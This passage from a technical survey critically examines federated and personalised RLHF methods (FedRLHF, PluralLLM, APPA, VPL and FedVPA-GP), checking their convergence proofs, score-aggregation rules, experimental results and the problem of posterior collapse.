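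A companion theorem on the number of samples has the same problem. To guarantee a gap of at most $\epsilon$, its proof requires $\lambda H_{\max} \le \mu\epsilon/(3L)$. Since $\mu$ can't exceed $L$, the feedback can change the reward by at most two thirds of the error allowed. The theorem also counts samples as the number of clients times the number of rounds, which leaves out the $\tau$ steps each client takes per round and the batch of answers it generates at each step.

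Fan and colleagues interpret the third term as a drawback of personalisation, but it looks like an artefact of the proof. $J$ already includes the feedback, so a gradient ascent step on $J$ accounts for it. The proof still subtracts $\lambda H_{\max}$ from each round's progress to allow for the worst case. Without that subtraction, the third term disappears. A heavier weight on feedback can still slow training, because it can increase $L$, $G$ and $\sigma$.

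The second term is doubtful for a different reason. Adding clients averages out the random noise in their updates, but not the part that the updates have in common. The proof treats both parts as noise. It also drops a term for how far the clients drift apart during local training, on the grounds that the learning rate is small. But the theorem fixes $\eta\tau$ at $1/L$, so the drift doesn't become negligible, and the dropped term doesn't shrink as clients join. Finally, the proof bounds the average gap over the rounds, which doesn't bound the gap of the policy with averaged parameters, because averaging the parameters of two good policies can produce a worse one.

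Labbi and colleagues derive bounds for their own algorithms in which adding clients reduces the noise, but a term for the differences between clients remains. They compare the shared policy with a benchmark in which every client has its own best policy, so some gap between the two would remain however well the server trained.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The assumption behind $\mu$ is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

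$$2\mu\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta)\big) \le \|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The further a policy's reward is from the best possible reward, the steeper the slope must be, so training cannot get stuck on a flat stretch with a poor policy.

Language models easily violate this condition. Suppose the long reply earns a reward of 1 and the short one 0, but the policy gives the long reply only 0.1% of the time. The expected reward is 0.001, far below the maximum of 1, yet the slope with respect to $d$ is also only about 0.001. The condition then requires $\mu$ to be at most $5\times10^{-7}$, which makes $L/\mu$ at least 190,000. As the probability of the long reply approaches zero, no positive $\mu$ satisfies the condition. A clinic faces this problem when the starting model hardly ever produces the style the clinic prefers.

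Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this example in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The slope for a prompt nearly vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers barely vary, even if those rewards are all low. This also holds for PPO. They found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets in a public text-generation benchmark. The IMDb film reviews did not have the problem. Fan and colleagues used the same reviews in the FedRLHF experiment with a language model, so that experiment gives little idea of how often the problem would arise elsewhere. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning helps. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

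Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong for reinforcement learning, but argue that PPO's smoother updates make it more reasonable. However, PPO limits the size of each step, and a small step across a flat stretch still makes little progress.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) introduced a weaker inequality, proved for simple policies that store a separate number for every choice. Its constant depends on the current policy, so it can become very small during training. Labbi and colleagues show that the average of several clients' objectives can violate even this inequality when each client's objective satisfies it. This particular failure does not occur when clients differ only in their rewards, because the average of their objectives is then the objective of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

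### The claimed trade-off with personalisation

To measure how far client $k$'s policy $\pi_k$ has moved from the global policy $\pi$, Fan and colleagues define a personalisation score:

$$P_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. If a clinic's copy gives the short reply 90% of the time and the global policy gives it 50% of the time, the score for that prompt is 0.37. The score measures distance only. A copy that had drifted into nonsense would also score highly.

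Their next theorem concerns $J_g$, the average intrinsic reward that the global policy earns:

$$J_g(\theta) \ge \frac1K\sum_k J_k^0(\pi_k) - C\cdot\frac1K\sum_k\sqrt{P_k(\theta)}, \qquad C = \frac{2\sqrt2\,(R_{\max}+\lambda H_{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$J_k^0(\pi_k)$ is the intrinsic reward that client $k$'s own policy earns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest intrinsic reward, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards, which is zero if each answer is a single decision. The theorem limits how much worse the global policy can be than the clients' own policies when the policies are close together. The limit is loose. In the example with 90% and 50%, it allows a loss of at least 1.7 times the largest reward, although shifting 40% of the probability can change the expected intrinsic reward by at most 0.8 times that reward.

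Fan and colleagues conclude that as $\lambda$ rises, the personalisation score grows with $\lambda^2$, global performance falls in proportion to $\lambda$, and training needs proportionally more samples. However, they prove only upper limits on the first two changes. For instance, a larger $\lambda$ could improve the intrinsic reward if a clinic's feedback mostly rewards correct answers. The growth in samples depends on an extra term that doesn't appear in their theorem on sample numbers.

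### Predicting film ratings

Neither experiment used live feedback from people. In the first, the clients were ten users chosen at random from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. A small neural network, not a language model, predicted whether a user would give a film at least four stars.

A simulator produced the feedback from the user's real ratings after adding random noise. It marked each prediction as too high, too low or about right, and corrected pairs of films that the model had ranked in the wrong order. Each client trained a local reward model on this feedback and updated its policy by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action. The theorems cover a different update, which follows the slope of the policy's expected reward.

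Over five rounds, global accuracy rose from 62.86% to 77.71%, averaged over five runs. Fan and colleagues describe this as the weighted average of the clients' accuracies, but those ranged from 55.54% to 75.28% in the last round. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the figures must measure different things. Fan and colleagues give no result for a model trained centrally or by one client alone, which makes it hard to tell how much federated training contributed.

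FedRLHF measured personalisation by the rank correlation between the model's ordering of films and each user's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The final values ranged from 0.06 to 0.61, so the model served some users much better than others. This correlation is different from the personalisation score in the theorem, which the paper never measured. With 50 clients, average accuracy again rose while the differences between clients widened.

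The task is easier than the clinics' problem for two reasons. The feedback comes from the same ratings that the model has to predict, so it never conflicts with the main objective. The model also receives the user's ID as an input, so it can predict that one user will give a film at least four stars and another will not, even though all users share its parameters. An assistant that receives only the patient's question cannot tell users apart this way.

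### Writing film reviews with GPT-2

The second experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Fan and colleagues divided 50,000 IMDb reviews among five clients, which represented review platforms, and each client trained its copy with PPO. Its reward was

$$R_k = \lambda_k R_{\text{sentiment}} + (1-\lambda_k) R_k^0,$$

where $R_k^0$ measures fluency by the probability that a language model gives to the text. The "human feedback", $R_{\text{sentiment}}$, came from DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify IMDb reviews as positive or negative. The five clients' weights were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

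The classifier provides a ready-made score for the quality that users care about, and the clinics have no such score. The clients differ only in how they weigh two shared terms, much as in FedMOA. No client prefers negative reviews, so a fluent, positive review suits all five. Their weights average 0.5, so on shared prompts the global policy has the same target as the middle client.

The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds in a single run. After about 1,500 samples, it was higher than the reward of a centrally trained model. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the clients' data and the regular averaging, but one run is weak evidence for that explanation. They also don't give the weights in the central model's reward, so the two rewards may not measure the same thing.

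The FedRLHF paper looks for personalisation by tracking each client's rewards on 30 fixed prompts. It reports that the combined reward followed sentiment more closely for clients that gave sentiment a higher weight. This would happen even if all five clients had identical models. If one model earned 0.8 for sentiment and 0.5 for fluency, the first client would record a combined reward of 0.53 and the last client 0.77.

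The separate terms are better evidence. The client with a weight of 0.9 had the largest increase in sentiment and a noticeable fall in fluency, while fluency stayed stable for the client with a weight of 0.1. This suggests that local training did make the copies diverge, though the evidence comes from few prompts and a single run.

### One global policy or a local copy

Averaging can cancel that pull. Suppose two clinics start from a policy that gives each reply half the time ($d=0$). Local training moves one clinic's copy to $d=1$, where it gives the short reply 73% of the time, and the other's to $d=-1$, where it gives it 27% of the time. The average is zero, so both clinics return to the starting policy, and the next round repeats the process. Patients benefit from the local training only if they talk to the local copy before the next server update replaces it.

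*Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), an overview of federated methods for AI agents, warns that a single global evaluator may be wrong for every client. FedRLHF avoids a global evaluator, but its global policy could also be wrong for every client. In the example of the two clinics, every patient gets an unwanted style half the time. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) similarly criticizes recent federated RLHF studies for concentrating on learning one global policy.

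As a remedy, Fan and colleagues mention that clients could keep some parameters of their own, but their algorithm doesn't include this. The film-rating model, for example, stores a list of numbers for each user, and normally only that user's client has data to adjust it. If the server averages these lists with the other parameters, as the description suggests, nine of ten equally weighted clients return the list unchanged and only a tenth of the adjustment survives each round. A client that kept its user's list locally would retain the whole adjustment and reveal less about its user.

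A client can also keep a full copy of the policy and continue training it after the last round. A KL penalty towards the global policy, with weight $\beta$, would control how far the copy moves. If the global policy gives two replies equal probability and a client's reward favours the short one by 2, the client's copy gives the short reply 73% of the time at $\beta=2$ and 88% at $\beta=1$. *FedGuide* (2026), a study of federated reinforcement learning, includes a baseline, FedKL, that uses such a penalty to reduce drift during training. FedKL still combines the clients' policies into a single global one, so no client keeps its own.

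A local copy helps more when clients disagree more. When Kim and colleagues trained a shared selector further on each client's own data, its accuracy improved far more for simulated clients with opposite tastes than for the real summary labellers. They also consider the extra local training a drawback, because clients have limited computing power. Training a full policy would take more computation than training a selector, and a client with few preference pairs could easily overfit.

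A local copy also loses the protection of averaging. If one clinic's reward model overrates a certain phrase, the other clinics' updates dilute the mistake in the global policy. A copy that trains alone can learn the mistake undiluted, and no one can detect it from the server.

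## PluralLLM and APPA: combining scores from groups

In FedRLHF, the clients' rewards are combined only indirectly, when the server averages the policy updates. If the server trains the policy itself and the clients send only scores, someone has to choose an explicit rule for combining the scores. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) built a scorer for such a system in *PluralLLM* and later compared possible rules. Their clients are groups of people, such as the respondents to a survey in one country.

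### Predicting how a group would answer

PluralLLM predicts what share of a group would choose each answer to a multiple-choice question. Zhao, Dang and Grover designed the predictor in *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) and trained it centrally on survey results. One survey question asks whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the EU, and respondents can also decline to answer. If 50%, 20%, 25% and 5% of a country's respondents choose these four options, those shares count as the country's preferences.

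A language model, Alpaca-7B, converts each question and answer option into a list of numbers, $x_i$. A lightweight transformer then receives many of these lists for one group. The first $m$ come with the group's shares $y_i$, and the transformer has to predict the shares for the rest. Training maximises

$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m},\, x_i\big).$$

The predictor learns to infer a group's outlook from the examples it receives, so it can serve a new group without further training if that group supplies a few answers. Zhao and colleagues report that it beat the strongest alternative by an average of 8.4% across 14 countries and 7.1% across 22 US demographic groups.

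Srewa and colleagues trained the same predictor with FedAvg on 60% of the countries and tested it on the other 40%. In each of 1,300 rounds, every training country's client made six passes over samples of its data, and the server weighted the clients' updates by how much data each held. Over four runs, the federated predictor scored about 4% higher on the unseen countries than a centrally trained one, and its scores were about as even across countries as the central predictor's.

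PluralLLM also reports that federated training converged 46% faster, because it came close to its final loss in 634 rounds, while central training needed 1,180 epochs. But a federated round makes six passes over each country's data, and a central epoch makes one. By round 634, federated training had made about 3,800 passes, more than three times as many as the central run. The 46% therefore reflects fewer rounds, not less computation, and the extra training may account for some of the 4%.

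### Turning predictions into scores

PluralLLM only predicts preferences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki) connects the predictor to PPO, and *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, April 2026) develops the method further. Before PPO begins, the server fine-tunes a language model on survey answers pooled across the groups. In the APPA experiments, the training label is the most common answer. Each PPO iteration then has three steps.

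1. The policy answers a batch of questions, and the server sends these rollouts to every group.
2. Each group gives its copy of the predictor a few of its own survey answers. It scores the rollouts against the resulting predictions and returns the scores.
3. The server combines the groups' scores into one reward per rollout and updates the policy, with the usual KL penalty.

The clients train nothing at this stage, so the method demands far less of their hardware than FedRLHF does.

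The experiments use two tasks. In one, the policy's rollout is a forecast of how a "typical group" would divide between the options, such as "0.65, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05". In the other, the policy ranks the options. The prompt never names a group, so every group scores the same output.

For forecasts, a group's score in APPA measures how close the forecast is to the group's predicted shares, and an exact match scores 1. APPA measures closeness with Jensen–Shannon divergence for countries and Wasserstein distance for US groups. Wasserstein distance takes account of the order of options such as "agree" and "strongly agree". For rankings, APPA uses a "Borda score", which differs from the Borda count in voting theory. With four options, it gives 0.4 for getting first place right, 0.3 for second, 0.2 for third and 0.1 for fourth. A random ranking of four options scores 0.25 on average.

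Every group uses the same formula on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores share the zero point that a minimum rule needs. But the formula measures distance from a group's predicted opinions, so a score of 0.6 may not mean the same degree of dissatisfaction in two countries.

The scores can also reveal what a group thinks. With two options and the Wasserstein measure, the score for a forecast of 100% for option A equals the share of the group that the predictor expects to choose A. A server that sent every group this forecast could learn their predicted opinions, even though the survey answers never left the groups.

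### Mean, minimum, maximum and alpha

The simplest rule takes the mean of the groups' scores. The minimum rule uses the lowest score for each answer. It resembles MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whichever group is worst off overall, but the minimum rule can pick a different group for every answer. The maximum rule uses the highest score, so only the score from the group that likes the answer most counts.

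Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, place all three in one family. For scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and a number $\alpha$ other than zero,

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

and $\mathrm{Agg}_0$ is the mean. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, and as it rises towards infinity, the maximum.

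Park and colleagues favour this family because it satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. Raising anyone's score must raise the total (monotonicity), and swapping two clients must leave it unchanged (symmetry). Small changes in scores can't make the total jump (continuity), and clients who are indifferent between two answers don't affect which one wins. Adding the same constant to everybody's scores doesn't change the ranking. Under the last axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving some reward from a better-off client to a worse-off one should not make the outcome worse.

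Two of these protections have limits. The constant must be the same for every client, so the clients still need a common zero point unless $\alpha$ is zero. The transfer principle fails when $\alpha$ is positive. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, scores of 1 and 0 combine to 0.62, but splitting the reward equally, so that each client gets 0.5, lowers the result to 0.5.

Park and colleagues also relate combining scores to pooling people's probabilities of choosing each answer. If each client's scores are shifted so that $e^{r}$ equals the client's probability of choosing an answer, $\alpha = 1$ averages the clients' probabilities and $\alpha = 0$ averages their scores. For the hundred clients who judged the tablet replies, averaging probabilities would favour the short reply, while averaging scores would favour the long one.

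### APPA's weights and fairness threshold

In Park and colleagues' rule, $\alpha$ is one fixed number for everybody. APPA gives each group its own weight, based on how well the policy has served it so far. The server keeps a history $h_g$ for each group, starting at zero, and updates it with the group's average score $\bar r_g$ on each batch:

$$h_g^{t} = 0.8\,h_g^{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_g^{\,t}, \qquad \alpha_g^{t} = \frac{e^{(1-h_g^{t-1})/T}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k^{t-1})/T}}.$$

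The weights sum to 1, and a group with a lower history gets a higher weight. The temperature $T$ is 0.1, which makes the weights steep, since a gap of 0.1 between two histories means that one group gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. The combined reward for an answer is then

$$R = \log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big).$$

The server uses this formula only when the groups' scores are uneven. To measure unevenness, it computes a fairness index, which Srewa and colleagues had already used to evaluate PluralLLM. For each rollout, let $m$ be the mean of the groups' scores and $s$ their standard deviation. The index is the average of

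$$\frac{1}{1+(s/m)^2}$$

over the batch, so it equals 1 when all groups give each rollout the same score. At or above a threshold, the server switches to the plain mean.

Suppose three clinics have histories of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The policy writes two replies, X and Y. The clinics score X at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and they score Y at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Rule | X | Y | Higher reward |
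|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.57 | X |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | Y |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | X |
| Alpha rule, $\alpha=-1$ | 0.63 | 0.57 | X |
| Alpha rule, $\alpha=-5$ | 0.49 | 0.56 | Y |
| APPA's weights | 0.13 | 0.22 | Y |

The fairness index is 0.87 for X and 0.99 for Y, or about 0.93 for the batch. For the same clinics, the 2025 evaluation's threshold of 0.9 would make the server fall back on the mean and favour X, while APPA's threshold of 0.99 would make it use the weights and favour Y.

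The logarithm and exponentials have little effect here. No exponent exceeds 1, so the formula behaves much like a weighted average, which would give X 0.38 and Y 0.60. Because the exponents are positive, the formula differs from that average by moving slightly towards the maximum rule. Only the weights protect a badly served group, and in the example one clinic has 84% of the weight. A group that no shared answer can satisfy will continue to have low past scores and keep most of the influence. A group could also gain influence by reporting scores lower than its true ones.

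The fairness index can also be high when groups are poorly served. If every group scores every answer at 0.3, the index is 1. The index also becomes less sensitive to a single low-scoring group as the number of groups grows. Suppose one group always gives the policy 0.4 while all the others give it 0.8. With twenty groups the index is 0.988, which is below APPA's threshold but far above the earlier one. With thirty groups it is 0.992, and even APPA's server would treat the scores as fair and take the mean.

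### The 2025 evaluation

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* compares the mean, minimum, maximum and adaptive rules under six ways of scoring an answer. The experiments trained Gemma-2-2B on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, with every available country as a client. The paper concludes that the adaptive rule was consistently fairer and had competitive average scores.

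Their results give weaker support than that. When the groups scored forecasts by Wasserstein distance, the adaptive rule and the mean produced the same fairness index (0.99), average distance (0.05) and worst-group distance (0.06). The two rules also tied on secondary measures, such as worst-group rank correlation (0.21). They tied just as closely when the groups used cosine similarity as the score.

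The likely explanation is that the adaptive weights were never used. Before PPO, the fine-tuned model already had a fairness index of 0.98 on the Wasserstein measure and 0.97 on cosine similarity. Both are over 0.9, the threshold above which the adaptive rule just takes the mean. On a score based on KL divergence, the model started at 0.88, and the two rules did give different results. The worst group's rank correlation was 0.18 under the adaptive rule and 0.29 under the mean.

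The Wasserstein and KL rewards are printed as distances, so a higher reward means a worse match. The policies improved, so the code presumably reverses the sign. If it does so after combining the scores, the "maximum" rule would use the score of the worst-served group instead of the best-served one.

The ranking task avoids this problem, because higher scores are better throughout. The table shows the results when the groups' rewards were Borda scores.

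| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule has the highest average score and the most even scores, but the mean rule gave the worst-served country a slightly higher score. In their discussion, the researchers say the adaptive rule's worst-group score is about 0.61, but in their table that is its average score.

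The maximum rule does surprisingly well, given that it ignores every group except the most satisfied one. When the groups' rewards were rank correlations, the worst group's Borda score was highest under this rule, at 0.44, compared with 0.42 under the adaptive rule. If the countries strongly disagreed, the maximum rule should have given some of them much lower scores than others. The researchers list as a limitation that the survey data may be relatively easy to align across groups.

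### APPA's results

Srewa and colleagues then raised the threshold, added two more models and included OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions with answers by demographic group. The table gives each policy's average score across groups, followed by the worst-served group's score. "Before PPO" refers to the model fine-tuned on the most common answers.

| Task and model | Before PPO | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
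|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, forecast: Gemma-2-2B | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, forecast: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, forecast: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking: Gemma-2-2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
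| Countries, ranking: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, ranking: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, forecast: Gemma-2-2B | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US groups, forecast: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
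| US groups, ranking: Gemma-2-2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, ranking: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

In every row, the worst-served group scores higher under APPA than under the mean. The largest gain is 28%, for Gemma-2-2B ranking options for countries, where the worst group's score rises from 0.359 to 0.461. But before any training, the model scored 0.434 for its worst group. Fine-tuning on the most common answers lowered this to 0.329, and most of APPA's gain made up for that loss. Compared with the untrained model, the improvement is 6%.

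APPA's gain over the mean is between 2% and 4% for the forecasts by Gemma and Llama. In the US ranking task, the worst groups hardly benefit. With Gemma and Qwen, all three rules left the worst group slightly below its score before PPO. The scores there are between 0.21 and 0.32, close to the 0.25 for a random ranking of four options.

The minimum rule outperformed APPA in one other case, when Qwen3-0.6B forecast the answers of US groups, with an average score of 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that such a small model responds too weakly to the reward for the adaptive weights to steer it.

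The mean rule trains directly for the average score, so no other rule should beat it on that measure if training goes well. Yet APPA has the higher average in ten of the eleven rows. With Qwen3-0.6B forecasting for countries, training on the mean didn't raise the average, which suggests PPO failed in that run. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the rule with how well each run happened to train, and the results include no spread over repeated runs.

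In the country forecasts, the weights also probably had little effect. Gemma's worst group under APPA scores only 0.018 below the average. If the histories differed by that much, the worst group would have about 1.2 times the weight of an average one. Such a small reweighting is unlikely to explain why every group scored higher. The gaps are wider in the ranking tasks, so the weights could matter more there.

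The paper doesn't explain a pattern in its fairness index. For Gemma's country forecasts, the index is exactly 0.0300 lower under the mean than under the minimum rule on all three closeness measures, and for Llama it is 0.0300 or 0.0301 lower. Separate training runs would not normally differ by such a constant amount. Srewa and colleagues also chart eight countries that all score between 0.88 and 0.89 with Gemma under APPA. The overall average is 0.861, so the chart leaves out the countries that the policy serves worst.

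### Surveys in place of replies

Both studies use PluralLLM's predictions as the training target and as the standard for the test. Srewa and colleagues use predictions because many countries answered only some of the questions. But if the predictor misjudges a country, the policy learns the mistake and scores well on the test for repeating it. The predictor could also make countries look more alike than they are, because it uses one averaged set of parameters for all of them. A single forecast would then score well for every country, and the fairness index would be high. Gemma's country forecasts under APPA have an index of 0.9994, which means that the countries' scores for a typical forecast vary by only about 2% of their mean. Testing against the available survey answers would show whether real opinions are that uniform.

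Forecasts also permit compromises that replies do not. Suppose everyone in one country chooses option A and everyone in another chooses B. On the Jensen–Shannon measure, a forecast of 50% each scores about 0.69 with both countries, while a forecast of 100% for A scores 1 with one and 0 with the other. The mean and the minimum therefore both favour the even forecast, although the countries' disagreement was supposed to make them favour different ones. The clinics' assistant has to send each patient one reply, so it can't satisfy two opposed tastes by stating how common each one is.

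Counting a group as one client hides disagreement within it. If 51% of a clinic's doctors prefer short replies and 49% prefer long ones, the ranking task records only that the clinic prefers short ones. A forecast keeps the split but doesn't show which doctors prefer which. A policy can serve every country about equally well on average and still serve the same minority badly in all of them. The groups in OpinionQA also overlap. A white Republican man from the South belongs to at least four of them, so his opinions count in each of those clients, which a real federated system would treat as separate data holders.

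If the prompt named the group, the policy could give each group its own forecast, which would reduce the need for compromise. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, think too little research has explored the overlap between pluralistic alignment, which tries to accommodate different value systems, and personalised federated learning.

Srewa and colleagues leave long-form text to future work and call designing group rewards for it an open challenge. The predictor can take the embedding of any prompt and reply, along with a score, so its structure isn't the main obstacle. Zhao and colleagues chose multiple-choice surveys because evaluating open-ended answers often requires expensive human labels. A clinic that wanted to use the method would need its doctors to rate enough replies to train the predictor, and more replies to test whether it had learned their preferences.

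## FedVPA-GP and group-debiased training: reward models for different kinds of user

PluralLLM's predictor infers a group's views from a few survey answers, but the server then merges every group's scores into one reward. The server could instead let the reward depend on the user. In the tablet question, the short reply would then score higher for one patient and the long reply for the other. The system would have to infer each patient's preference from a few comparisons, because nobody labels patients by the replies they like.

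### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a way to do this with centrally held data. Variational preference learning (VPL) describes each user by a short list of numbers, $z$, which the model never observes and has to infer. A network called the encoder reads a few of the user's preference pairs and outputs a guess at $z$. The guess is a normal distribution with a mean and a variance, so it can stay vague when the pairs give little to go on. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input:

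$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big).$$

Suppose $z$ is a single number and the short reply's reward exceeds the long one's by $2z$. The same reward model can then represent both a user with $z=1$, who picks the short reply 88% of the time, and a user with $z=-1$, who picks it 12% of the time.

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over users and their pairs:

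$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $D_u$ is the set of pairs from user $u$, $q$ is the distribution the encoder predicts for $z$, and $p$ is the prior, a standard normal distribution that is the same for every user. The first term is higher when $z$ helps to predict which answer the user chose. The second term penalises differences between $q$ and the prior, which discourages the encoder from memorising each user's data.

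Poddar and colleagues found that some values of $z$ produced much larger gaps between rewards than others, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. The same problem of scale affects any comparison of rewards between clients. Poddar and colleagues replaced the raw reward with the probability that a user with that $z$ would prefer the answer to others in the data. This probability is again the Borda count, computed separately for each kind of user, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

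For the language experiments, the researchers simulated users from a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers on several qualities. Some users always chose the more helpful answer and others the more honest one, and the researchers removed pairs on which both kinds of user would agree. With GPT-2 as the base model, VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. With four kinds of user, VPL predicted 61.5% and the ordinary model 53.5%.

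### Posterior collapse

The encoder can produce the same estimate of $z$ for every user, a failure called posterior collapse. The reward then no longer depends on $z$, and VPL is back to a single reward for all users. Koo and colleagues argue that federated training makes this collapse likely because each client has few pairs, often all of one kind.

A small example shows why the number of pairs matters. Suppose half the clients always prefer short replies and half always prefer long ones. A reward model that ignores $z$ gives each reply a 50% chance, for a loss of 0.69 per pair. Now suppose the encoder gives a client's $z$ a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and $z$ is the gap between the two rewards. The loss falls by 0.55 to about 0.14 per pair, but the KL term is 2.3. If the objective sums the loss over all the client's pairs and adds the KL term once with $\beta=1$, this $z$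 lowers the total only if the client has at least five pairs. With fewer pairs, a less informative $z$ is better, and with only one pair, it is best for $z$ to carry no information.

A second problem arises when a client has data from only one kind of user. During local training, it can fit that user's preferences by changing the shared reward model, without using $z$ at all. The server then averages these changes with opposite ones from other clients.

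But scarce data can't be the whole explanation. Koo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, which would cut the penalty in the example to 0.02, far less than the reduction in prediction loss from a single pair. Collapse also happens when one organisation holds all the data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL centrally on four kinds of simulated user. With two Llama models and three values of $\beta$, all below 0.0001, no part of $z$ varied noticeably between users. With the smaller model, VPL correctly predicted 57.0% of choices and an ordinary reward model 57.1%.

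Kim and Kim attribute the problem to noisy choices, the difficulty of compressing long texts into a few numbers, and a reward model that can predict many choices from the answers alone. They create an opposite for each user by reversing all the user's choices, and penalise the encoder unless the mean of $z$ changes sign. Together with changes to how the model represents and uses $z$, this raised accuracy to 61.6%.

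Their results with two kinds of user show that a hidden variable can differ between users without helping prediction, so variation in $z$ is not enough to rule out collapse. At one setting, 88% of the dimensions of $z$ varied between users, yet VPL's accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the ordinary model. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports posterior collapse, in two simulated robot tasks, but that was a different failure, a numerical breakdown in which the encoder returned invalid numbers.

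### How FedVPA-GP works

Koo and colleagues presented FedVPA-GP at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It adds a hidden variable to a binary selector like the one in FedBis and uses two mechanisms meant to prevent collapse.

Each client runs the chosen and rejected answers through a frozen language model and subtracts one internal representation from the other. A small encoder turns the difference into the mean and variance of a $z$ with 32 dimensions. In place of the standard prior, client $i$ then uses a mixture of the distributions that other clients reported in the previous round:

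$$p_i(z) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

Under the standard prior, moving one dimension of $z$ from 0 to 3 adds 4.5 to the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$. Under the mixture prior, the same move adds nothing if the client puts all its weight on a peer with the same distribution. The $z$ of a client with few preference pairs can therefore end up near those of similar clients instead of returning to zero.

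The client learns the weights $w_j$ through a Gumbel-Softmax step. It keeps a positive number $\pi_j$ for each peer, adds random noise $g_j$ to its logarithm, and computes

$$w_j = \frac{e^{(\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(\log \pi_k + g_k)/\tau}}.$$

Picking the peer with the highest noisy score would amount to drawing one at random in proportion to $\pi_j$. But training can't pass gradients through an all-or-nothing choice, so the formula spreads the weight smoothly across peers. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the weights closer to a single choice. Without noise, $\pi_j$ values of 0.8 and 0.2 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at $\tau=1$, the setting used in the experiments, and 0.996 and 0.004 at $\tau=0.25$.

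The mixture can't prevent collapse by itself, because if every client's $z$ sits at zero, so does the mixture. FedVPA-GP therefore also keeps a set of $M$ prototypes, points in the space of $z$ that stand for kinds of user. The server sorts the clients' average $z$ values into $M$ groups of equal size and assigns each group a prototype. The clients then add a loss

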